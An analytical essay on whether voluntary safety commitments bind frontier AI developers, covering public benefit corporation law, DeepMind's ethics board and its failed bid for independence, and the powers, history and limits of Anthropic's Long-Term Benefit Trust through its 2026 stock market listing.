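# Trusts, charters and voluntary commitments: do self-imposed guardrails bind frontier AI developers?

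## Guardrails outside the law: trusts, charters and promises

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Several of these companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have made voluntary commitments, which are promises about safety that no law required. Between them, they have given people with no financial stake a say over who runs the company, published policies on when to hold a model back, and signed pledges alongside their competitors. People dispute whether such commitments bind, meaning whether they change what a company does when keeping them is expensive.

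### Who controls a company

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its corporate law sets the usual pattern. Shareholders ("stockholders" in Delaware law) elect a board of directors and can remove its members. The board appoints the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff. Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty on someone else's behalf. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, they owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Courts give directors who meet these duties wide latitude. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not normally overturn a board's decision just because it turned out badly.

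Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's note on a recent judgment, gives the limit on this latitude in ordinary corporations: directors may weigh the interests of employees, customers or the public only so far as doing so also serves the shareholders financially. A board has many ways to argue that caution serves shareholders financially, since a disaster would ruin the company's reputation and drive customers away, so the law by itself will rarely force a board to break a safety promise.

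Directors face stronger pressure from stockholders. Companies often pay directors in shares, and only stockholders can elect, remove and sue them, as Anthropic pointed out when it announced its own governance structure. People whom a model might harm have none of these powers if they own no shares.

Delaware lawyers have a serious defence of this arrangement. Directors who answer to several groups can always claim they were serving one of them, so a court can more easily tell when directors have failed if they answer to only one. Anyone who wants boards to answer for public safety as well as profit has to explain who would enforce that duty.

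### Why a safety promise is hard to keep

A safety promise is usually hardest to keep when it matters. A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales and perhaps its place in the field, and if a competitor releases a similar model a month later, the public is hardly safer. A Fortune (2026) piece on Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, includes a blunt statement of the problem: "We're only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs. Anthropic's answer is that a commercially strong company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices. That may be right, but the same argument also gives the company a reason never to fall behind, which makes a long pause harder to justify.

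Investors add to the pressure because they fund computing power and staff and expect a return. Anthropic explains the conflict in terms of externalities, which are costs or benefits that a deal between two parties imposes on a third who never agreed to it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI developer over price, but the general public has no contract with it and so cannot charge it for risk. Anthropic argues that these externalities may be larger in AI than in any earlier industry, and that laws and norms have yet to catch up. The company also holds that safety and profit seldom conflict in day-to-day business, but it expects them to conflict in extreme cases, for example where careful testing for catastrophic risks would mean losing the chance to be first to market. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account, but it is right about where the difficulty lies, since a guardrail's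 success in ordinary business may be little evidence that it would hold in an extreme case.

Whoever makes a promise can also usually revise it. In 2023 Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI and incorporated it in Nevada as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that includes a duty to the public. According to a CNBC report relayed in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, state records show that xAI dropped the status about a year later, in May 2024, while Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI.

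### Three kinds of guardrail

Some guardrails are rules about control. A company can give a trust the power to elect directors, as Anthropic did with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, or place the business under a non-profit parent, as OpenAI did. It can also write a public purpose into its charter, the founding document that sets out its powers and classes of shares. These rules change who makes decisions, or whose interests that person must consider, rather than giving instructions about any particular model. Their strength is that the chief executive usually cannot change them alone.

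The main example of a company's own policies is the safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities in a developer's models to safeguards the developer will apply. It usually sets a capability threshold. Once a model can, for instance, give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must strengthen its security or stop. A framework can be far more specific than a charter, but the company that wrote it also runs the tests, interprets the results and writes any new version.

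Joint pledges are promises that several developers make together, often with a government as host. They directly address competitive pressure, because a developer loses less by holding back when it knows its rivals will too. But each signatory has to trust the others to keep their word. A pledge that every company will sign is also likely to be looser than one the most cautious company would write alone, and it doesn't restrain developers who don't sign.

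### What a public benefit corporation must balance

The public benefit corporation, or PBC, is the most common legal basis for rules about control, and its terms are easy to overstate. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. Anthropic's charter names its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

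Anthropic describes the law as permitting its directors to strike this balance. The statutory wording is stronger, since the board "shall" do so, and Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, writes that PBC directors "can and must balance". But hardly anyone can enforce this duty. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. A director meets the duty to the company and its stockholders if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders with a large enough holding may sue over the balance. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on its public-benefit goals and how far it has met them, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

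On 29 July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery gave its first written decision on what this means when control of a PBC changes hands. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, was short of cash after failing to raise equity. Two of its lenders, which already held about a quarter of its common stock, offered a rescue loan that would let them convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each. The share price in the last funding round, in 2021, was $15.50. Converting the debt would raise the lenders' holding to about 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had approved the deal, arguing that it had not searched hard enough for a better offer.

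In an ordinary Delaware company, such a claim would have triggered the *Revlon* rule, under which directors who sell control must follow a process reasonably designed to get the best price. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the rule cannot apply to a PBC, whose directors have to weigh more than price, and he dismissed the suit. Cooley notes that the win was narrow. The plaintiffs challenged only the search for a better price. They did not allege that the committee had failed to inform itself about the public benefit or other people's interests, so the court did not examine how well it had weighed them. The judge also left open whether an adapted, stricter form of review might apply to the sale of a PBC.

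Under the ruling, a PBC board that turned down a high bid because the buyer looked reckless would have a good defence. So, most likely, would a board that considered the risks, decided that profit should prevail this time, and kept proper minutes. PBC status therefore protects directors who want to keep a costly safety promise but puts little pressure on those who don't. Anthropic concedes that the status lets directors lawfully weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. That is why it became a PBC as a first step and added a trust on top. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the arrangement.

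Giving up PBC status has also become easier. Until 2020, a Delaware company needed the approval of a supermajority of its stockholders to become a PBC or to stop being one. The state then removed that requirement, so a company that wants a stricter rule for leaving now has to adopt one itself.

### DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for independence

The idea of protecting AI safety through a company's structure is older than Anthropic or OpenAI. When Google bought the London research company DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400m, it agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board that would guard against abuse of the technology. Neither company mentioned the board when announcing the sale, and the public learned of it through a leak.

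Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian for its January 2017 article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that, to his knowledge, Google's offer was not the best in purely financial terms. He said DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral" board, though he added that he had not been privy to the negotiations. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to name the board's members or describe its discussions. It had given the newspaper one on-the-record answer, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the company had convened the board, that it was internal, and that its purpose for the moment was to educate its own members. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the case for this kind of oversight, defended the silence, arguing that it was more important for a board concerned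 with long-term questions to be good than to be set up quickly.

Secrecy was a choice, though, since DeepMind set up a second board for its work with British hospitals, published the members' names, and promised that they would serve unpaid and speak freely. Google itself tried an outside ethics board with eight members in 2019. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reported that the company shut it down after just over a week, amid controversy over who was on it.

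DeepMind's leaders meanwhile wanted something firmer than an advisory board. 9to5Google relayed a report that DeepMind, not its parent company, would keep control of any artificial general intelligence it built, meaning a system able to take on any task a human can. For years senior managers negotiated with Google for an independent legal structure. One idea was a structure used by non-profit groups, because the founders thought that no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The details come from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

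DeepMind's bid most likely failed because of its timing. Before the sale, the founders could walk away to another buyer, and they used that freedom to get a promise. Afterwards Google owned the company and, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, covered its large losses, so DeepMind had little left to bargain with. In 2021, the year the bid failed, Anthropic wrote an early version of its trust into the documents of its Series A, an early funding round, while its founders still had the stronger bargaining position.

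The guardrails that remained at DeepMind depended on policy and on people, and both have changed. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes his unsuccessful campaign, as a research scientist there, against the company's retreat from a promise that its AI would never go into weapons. Hassabis, who had led the talks on independence, is stepping down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

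### Four questions to ask of any promise

Trusts, frameworks and pledges differ in form, but the same four questions apply to each. What did the company promise? Who can demand that the company keep the promise, and be heard? Who can undo it? And what happened when keeping it meant giving something up?

The board of a hypothetical developer, Larch, adopts a policy not to release any model that could give real help in making a biological weapon until outside testers have confirmed that the safeguards work. The promise is fairly clear, although "real help" leaves room for argument and Larch picks the testers. Nobody outside the company can enforce it. Employees can object and journalists can write about it, but the board decides, and it can repeal the policy by majority vote at any meeting.

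In its first year Larch builds a model that falls well short of the threshold and releases it on schedule, so the company keeps its promise without having to delay a release. In the second year a new model exceeds the threshold, the testers ask for three months, and a competitor is about to launch. Larch might wait, or it might release the model anyway and accept the criticism. Or the board might amend the policy the week before the release so that a team of Larch's own staff counts as "outside" testers, and then release on time. In that last case nobody could point to a broken promise, which is why who can undo a commitment matters as much as its wording.

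Suppose now that an independent trust elects most of Larch's directors. The trustees can threaten to replace a board that weakens the policy, so the board has reason to fear someone besides the shareholders. But the trust doesn't make the promise any clearer. The trustees may also never use their power, or may not hear of the amendment in time to act.

Larch's first year also shows why keeping a promise is different from changing course because of it. Many commitments cover things a developer would have done anyway, such as testing a product before selling it, so a perfect record of keeping them is weak evidence that they bind. A developer can also break a promise that has changed its behavior. If Larch had planned no outside testing but, because of the policy, waited six weeks of the promised three months, it would have broken its promise and still acted more cautiously than it would have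 without the policy.

Hassabis said in 2016 that DeepMind's ethics board existed and had met, so Google may well have kept its promise in the narrow sense. But no public evidence shows that the board changed any of Google's decisions. If Tallinn is right, the promise did change DeepMind's behaviour, because DeepMind accepted a lower price in return for it.

Showing that a promise changed a company's behaviour requires some idea of what the company would have done without it. The best evidence is an existing plan that the company dropped at a loss others can see, such as a delayed release or a lost contract. A company's own explanation of why it waited counts for less, since a developer whose product was not ready has an incentive to credit its principles for the delay.

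## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works and what it has done

Anthropic's seven co-founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that some of the company's directors would answer to people with no financial stake in it. The trust took its present form in 2023. It has places for five trustees, whose main power is to elect and remove those directors. The trustees don't manage Anthropic or have authority over its staff. When Anthropic announced the trust, it called the arrangement an experiment and was not ready to recommend the design to others.

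### The design of 2023

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named people. A grandmother might leave a house to trustees for her two grandchildren, who could take the trustees to court if they let it fall down. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, in which the trustees serve a stated purpose and there are no named beneficiaries to sue them. Anthropic chose this form and gave the trust the same purpose as the company. The trustees must consider more than safety. According to Morley and colleagues, the terms require them to see that Anthropic combines its mission with the pursuit of profit and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trustee who set out to stop the company making money would probably be in breach.

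The trust's property is Class T stock, which Anthropic created by amending its charter when it closed its Series C funding round. Only the trust holds this stock, which is worth almost nothing financially but carries the right to fill certain board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust originally held 1,000 Class T shares and that a charter amendment in September 2026 merged them into one.

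The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, later two and eventually three, which would be a majority. Each increase depended on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised, and the majority had to come within four years. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few overseers and needs more checks as its effect on society grows. Anthropic also gave investors in the Series C and later rounds a director of their own.

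Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the sitting trustees have chosen new ones, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues regularly decide whether to keep them. Trustees hold no Anthropic equity and take no share of its profits, and Anthropic pays them only for their time. A trustee who neglects the job risks only their reputation and perhaps their seat.

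Under a separate agreement, the trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to the benefit. It must also warn the trustees before it takes certain steps that would significantly alter the company. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, from AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI developers' safety practices, reports that the charter requires, for example, five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the total votes. According to loops, Anthropic must also tell the trustees before it transfers a sufficiently capable model.

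Notice is weaker than a veto, and on loops' reading, trustees who disliked a plan could stop it only through the directors they had elected. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, goes further, describing the trust as able to block important decisions. Both could be right if the trust blocks decisions through the board, but the documents that would settle this were still private when the two pieces appeared in October 2026.

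### Who can enforce the trust, and who could rewrite it

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue careless trustees, so someone else needs the right to sue. Anthropic's lawyers gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but did not publish the required percentage or period. Their account does not mention any such right for employees or the public.

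The people who can enforce the trust are therefore the people it exists to restrain. If the trustees became passive, or too friendly with management, Anthropic would have little reason to take them to court. If they became obstructive, stockholders might claim that the trustees had neglected the profit-making half of their purpose. AI Lab Watch thought this enforcement right sounded like a straightforward way for stockholders to subvert the trust. That probably overstates the risk, since a court would hold the trustees to a purpose that includes the public's interests, and stockholders would have to show a breach, not just a decision they disliked. Still, the right can only push the trustees toward the interests of management and stockholders.

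The trustees could change the trust by agreement with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust's power grew. Anthropic called this route a "failsafe" and defended it by arguing that few people get a new structure right at the first attempt.

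AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and found that it gives stockholders two ways to meet the thresholds for amending the provisions that protect the trust.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate consent of three groups, all of them needed | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
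| A single count of all voting stock, leaving out the trust's | 75% | 85% |

A charter amendment of this kind also needed the votes of three-quarters of the directors. On a board of five that meant four, so any two directors could block it. Once the trust had elected three directors, they could block such an amendment even if one of them voted for it.

How well this protected the trust depends on who was trying to change it. Amazon and Google turned out to hold no voting stock, though AI Lab Watch's earlier post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had raised the concern that together they might control enough shares to reach a supermajority. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table* reports that no venture capital firm owns more than 2% of the company, and that Anthropic told investors it wanted to keep any one of them from gaining outsized control. Outside investors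 would have had great trouble assembling 85% of the votes from such small holdings.

Until November 2025, founders and investors acting together could have satisfied the stockholder part of the test with a bare majority of each group. The thresholds therefore protected the trust more against impatient investors than against founders who had changed their minds and won over the investors. The trust matters most in the second case, because both the managers and the owners then want the profitable course.

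These numbers may not be the failsafe that Anthropic described. AI Lab Watch suspected that the private trust agreement contained a separate failsafe. After reading the charter as amended in September 2026, loops found nothing in it that let stockholders override the trust and concluded that the way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement.

### The private documents

Before Anthropic's stock market listing, outsiders could buy a copy of the company's charter from Delaware, but they could not read the trust agreement, which governs the trustees, or the voting agreement, which the charter mentions in connection with the trust. loops points out that the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. If it does, the trustees have less freedom than Anthropic's public descriptions suggest.

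AI Lab Watch asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least to explain how the trust's powers could change and promise to announce any change. It took the secrecy as a bad sign. Publishing a few percentages would do Anthropic almost no harm, it argued, unless the percentages looked weak. As a compromise, it suggested letting an auditor read the agreement and report on it. It did not insist that the trust be as strong as possible, and accepted that there might be good reasons for someone to have power over the trustees.

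Investor confidentiality would hardly justify withholding the rules for removing a safeguard that the company advertises to the public. Companies often keep agreements with their investors private, and a trust agreement might refer to terms that an investor negotiated in confidence, but the company could black out those lines. The Oversight Board (2023), which Meta created to review its decisions about what users may post, publishes its trust agreement and its amendments, so anyone can read Meta's commitment to follow the board's rulings on individual posts.

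Anthropic responded with descriptions of the trust. It published its own summary in 2023, and its lawyers published another. In May 2024 its general counsel, Brian Israel, took questions from a reporter for TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, who also reviewed a copy of the incorporation documents. Neither AI Lab Watch nor loops reports any reply to the request for publication. On 22 October 2026, four weeks before the listing, the Wall Street Journal still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. loops had hoped the listing process would force Anthropic to release the documents, but wanted the company to do so without waiting.

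### Trustees and directors to October 2026

The trust's appointments are easier to follow, because Anthropic announces them.

| Date | Change | Trustees in office | Trust-elected directors on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First trustees: Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson | 5 | 0 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 | 0 |
| By April 2024 | Christiano leaves and joins the US AI Safety Institute | 3 | 0 |
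| May 2024 | The trust elects Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent | 3 | 1 |
| May 2025 | The trust elects Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | 3 | 2 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joins the trust | 4 | 2 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joins the trust; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 | 2 |
| Early 2026 | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joins the board | 3 | 3 |
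| Spring 2026 | The trust elects Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | 3 | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns from the board | 3 | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joins the trust | 4 | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joins the trust | 5 | 3 (on 7 October) |

Anthropic did not credit the trust when it announced Liddell's appointment to the board. loops attributes the choice to the trust by elimination, and the arithmetic supports this. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said that trust-appointed directors were now a majority of the board. The board then had seven members, so the majority had to include Liddell.

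The trust was late at every stage. According to early press reports, it was to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Kreps did not join the board until May 2024. By then Anthropic had raised enough money to bring the later stages forward, so the trust was due to control two seats from July 2024 and three, a majority, from November 2024. It elected Hastings in May 2025, ten months late, and gained its majority in spring 2026, about a year and a half late.

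Strictly speaking, Anthropic kept its promise to give the trust the right to elect a majority of the board within four years, and the trust gained that right well before the deadline. But the trustees did not elect all the directors they could, perhaps because good candidates were hard to find or because nobody felt any hurry. In the meantime, directors the trust had not chosen outnumbered those it had, while Anthropic grew into a company that investors valued at $965 billion by May 2026.

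The makeup of the board also changed. The 2023 plan was for five seats, with three for the trust, one for common stockholders and one for holders of preferred stock. By October 2026 the board had seven seats. The trust had four, common stockholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, and holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi.

One of those four seats was empty. Kreps had left in May, which loops presumes was because of a conflict of interest, and the trustees had still not replaced him on 7 October. That left three trust-elected directors facing three others. The chief executive normally gets a second vote to break a tie, so for those five months the trust could not count on winning a vote, even though it had a majority of the seats. Its directors had outnumbered the rest only briefly, between Narasimhan's arrival and Kreps's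 departure.

Seats on the trust itself stayed empty for longer. The trust had all five trustees for its first few months, but did not have five again until Stubbs's appointment, which CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported on 21 October 2026. For much of that time, three trustees held the power to choose Anthropic's board. When Bernanke became the fourth in July, Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported that the company planned to add a fifth later.

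The trust's expertise has also shifted. Christiano was a technical AI safety researcher. None of the five trustees in office in late October 2026 has made a career in that field, though Cuéllar co-led California's working group on frontier models. The others come from global health, national security, economics and physics. The trustees may well ask better questions than a panel of specialists would, but they have to rely on others, above all Anthropic, for the information they need to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

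### No decision the trust is known to have changed

No public source documents a decision at Anthropic that the trust changed. The trust's only known acts are the appointments in the table. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees advise the board and the company's leaders on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. The company also consults them on changes to its safety framework. Because this advice is private, the public record would look much the same whether the trustees had talked Anthropic out of something serious or had never disagreed with it.

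There is little sign that the trust has put people on the board whom the company would not otherwise have chosen, which might have counted as influence. A company preparing to sell shares to the public would be glad to have the co-founder of Netflix, a former finance chief of Microsoft and the head of a large drug company as directors. AI Lab Watch asked how the trust had picked Kreps and found no answer.

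Shah, the trust's chair, has explained some of the choices. In Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), he credits Hastings with leadership experience, philanthropy and a commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity, which supports the claim about his commitment. Narasimhan is a better fit for the trust's purpose, as he has overseen more than 35 new medicines in an industry where regulators must be satisfied that a product is safe before it can be sold. None of the four directors came from AI safety research. The trustees may, reasonably, have wanted people whom the founders would listen to, but the choices would also be consistent with a trust that mostly approved the company's own shortlist.

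### Whether choosing directors is a real power

In December 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, and would not be able to even after its powers had fully phased in (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes from Anthropic's 2026 prospectus that the trust elects and removes directors but has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

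This is accurate, but it understates the trust's power. Stockholders in an ordinary company can't sack the chief executive either, because only the board can. But chief executives pay close attention to what large stockholders want, usually long before anyone calls a vote. If trust-elected directors know that the trustees can remove them, and Amodei knows that those directors could remove him, the trustees may have a good deal of influence, and the trust could succeed, even if they never use their powers.

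The argument depends on several conditions, including that the directors elected by the trust can outvote the others. Until recently, the charter made this harder than it looked. According to loops, earlier versions allowed certain matters, listed in a private agreement, to require the approval of either the preferred stockholders' director or 61% of all directors. Even if the trust had filled all three of its seats on the five-member board, its directors would have made up only 60% and needed another director's support on those matters. The September 2026 charter no longer contains this rule, but by then the vacant seat had produced the tie.

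Directors chosen by the trust, such as Hastings and Narasimhan, must use their own judgement in striking the balance required of any public benefit corporation's directors. The trustees can replace a director who they think strikes it badly, but they can't tell him how to vote.

The trustees' biggest difficulty is probably time. Suppose Anthropic was about to release a model before testing it properly. The trustees would first have to find out, which depends on what the company tells them. They could then press the directors they had elected to delay the release. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others, but they would have to find people willing to join a board during a dispute, and those people would need to learn enough to vote responsibly. A release can happen within days, so customers would most likely be using the model before the new directors could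 act.

The trustees would also know that the stockholders might have a way to change the trust. AI Lab Watch points out that such a power can constrain trustees even if it is never used, because trustees who expect to lose their authority in a confrontation may avoid one. A clear legal right does not guarantee the result either. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days after pressure from staff and from Microsoft, the company's main investor. When Anthropic's customers and investors asked Israel that weekend whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, he said it could not, but Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing the trust, thought it could.

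Trustees have to work through directors, which makes a sudden dismissal less likely, as Israel says, but also makes the trust slow in an emergency. It seems better suited to questions that take months, such as who should succeed Amodei, or whether his pay should depend on safety as well as revenue. This is roughly what Anthropic intended, since it has always expected the trust to deal mainly with long-range issues. But it leaves the trust poorly suited to halting a dangerous release, which some people expect it to do.

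Anthropic then changed its share classes before the listing. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told The Irish Times that the changes "watered down" the trust's authority, but he did not think they fundamentally changed how the company is governed (*After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026).

### Evidence from Danish foundations

Anthropic's trust is too young to show whether trustees with no financial stake make good overseers. Denmark has a much longer record of this kind of oversight. Non-profit bodies called industrial foundations hold controlling stakes in many large Danish companies, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. These foundations have no owners of their own, and their charters usually require them to look after the company and give money to good causes.

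In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and his colleagues found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark replaced their managers less often than comparable companies, relied less on debt and survived longer. Earlier work by Thomsen and Caspar Rose on companies listed in Copenhagen found no sign that foundation ownership hurt financial performance. These findings count against the common assumption that a company will lose direction or decline unless someone at the top stands to get rich.

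*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), by Thomsen and Yale law professor Henry Hansmann, reports that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation kept more distance from the company, for instance by having fewer people serve on both boards. Anthropic's design looks sound in this respect, since its trustees are separate from the company's management and hold no equity.

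The foundation that controls about three-quarters of Novo Nordisk's votes is a recent example of such an owner using its power. In October 2025, after a disagreement over how quickly to renew the board, the company's chair and six other directors announced they would leave, and the foundation's own chair took over. So a body with no private owners can replace most of a board when it is determined to. But the foundation's motive was largely commercial, because Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to a competitor in weight-loss drugs.

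That limits how far the Danish evidence applies to Anthropic. The studies measured survival and financial results, and a company can do well on both while exposing the public to risk. The Danish foundations also own shares, so the money they give away depends on the company's profits. This gives them a financial reason to watch the business closely, which Anthropic's trustees lack, but perhaps less reason to accept a loss to protect the public. The results may also reflect a selection effect, because founders tend to leave a company to a foundation when it is already solid.

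The legal setting also differs. A Danish foundation's capital is permanently separate from the founder's, and a public authority supervises the foundation and must approve important changes to its charter. Anthropic and its larger stockholders are the only parties known to have a right to sue Anthropic's trustees for neglecting their purpose.

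## Anthropic's stock market listing and the ways to override the trust

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential investors. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It ended the first day with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The listing brought in many new owners who expect a return. The new voting rules that came with it give the founders more formal power over investors, and to some extent over the trust, than they had when the company was private.

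### Five classes of share

The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that contains the prospectus, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
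| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the "Class T directors"; no vote on general shareholder matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None |

Class N lets business partners own large stakes without voting power. If a partner sells to an unconnected buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes. Shares in Classes T, F and E carry votes but give their holders no profit.

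The founders' share was a late addition. Anthropic drafted its filing seven times, and a deal lawyer who compared the drafts in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found no Class F share in the first, which left control with the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in September 2026 Anthropic was asking existing shareholders to approve the founders' share, modelled on one at the software company Palantir. The company therefore changed the balance of control between founders and trustees a few weeks before it sold shares to the public.

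### How seven founders cast one vote

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article on the final prospectus, says some decisions need more than a simple majority.

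The Class F share's number of votes adjusts so that it always has 50.1% of the total. If Class A shareholders have 1,000 million votes, Class F has about 1,004 million. If the company then issues another 500 million Class A shares, Class F rises to about 1,506 million. Founders who start with a majority of the votes usually lose it as their company issues more shares, but Anthropic's founders can't lose theirs that way.

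The seven founders also own about 22% of the ordinary (Class A) shares, after selling a small part of their holdings in the offering, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. Adding 22% of the remaining 49.9% to the Class F vote gives them about 61% of the total. They can vote their ordinary shares separately, so a founder overruled in Founder LLC can still use those shares to oppose the other members, though to little effect.

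Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they could not swing a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". They could do so only if the founders can't reach a majority among themselves. Suppose one founder has left, the other six are split three to three on a proposal, and Class A shareholders favour it by 60 to 40. The Class F vote would then generally divide 60 to 40 as well, provided enough Class A shareholders took part, and the proposal would pass. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) said public shareholders would have "zero voice" in running the company, which is close to true as long as four founders agree.

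### The board's seventh seat

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust alone elects three directors, according to Ortutay's Associated Press report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay writes the founders will probably control.

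The filing's cover page says that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove a majority of the board, and NPR counts four directors as the trust's. But if the committee has a veto over one of those four seats, the trust alone controls only three, one short of a majority.

The founders can't fill the seventh seat with their own candidate either, because the trust makes the nomination. When there is no dispute, the rule is a reasonable way to choose a director with the deciding vote, because it probably produces someone both sides respect. In a dispute, the committee can use the rule to keep the seat empty or to keep a director whom the trustees want to remove.

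Anthropic's nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, which Nasdaq allows because Anthropic is a "controlled company". Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder or group has more than half the voting power for electing directors. A Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, attributes Anthropic's controlled status to the trust's power over the board, while the lawyer writing for Legal 500 connects it to the Class F share. Anthropic otherwise follows the normal rules, with a majority of independent directors on the board and only independent directors on the audit and compensation committees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

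If Reuters is right about the source of the exemption, the trust's power to elect most of the board allows a founder to sit on the committee that can reject the trust's candidate.

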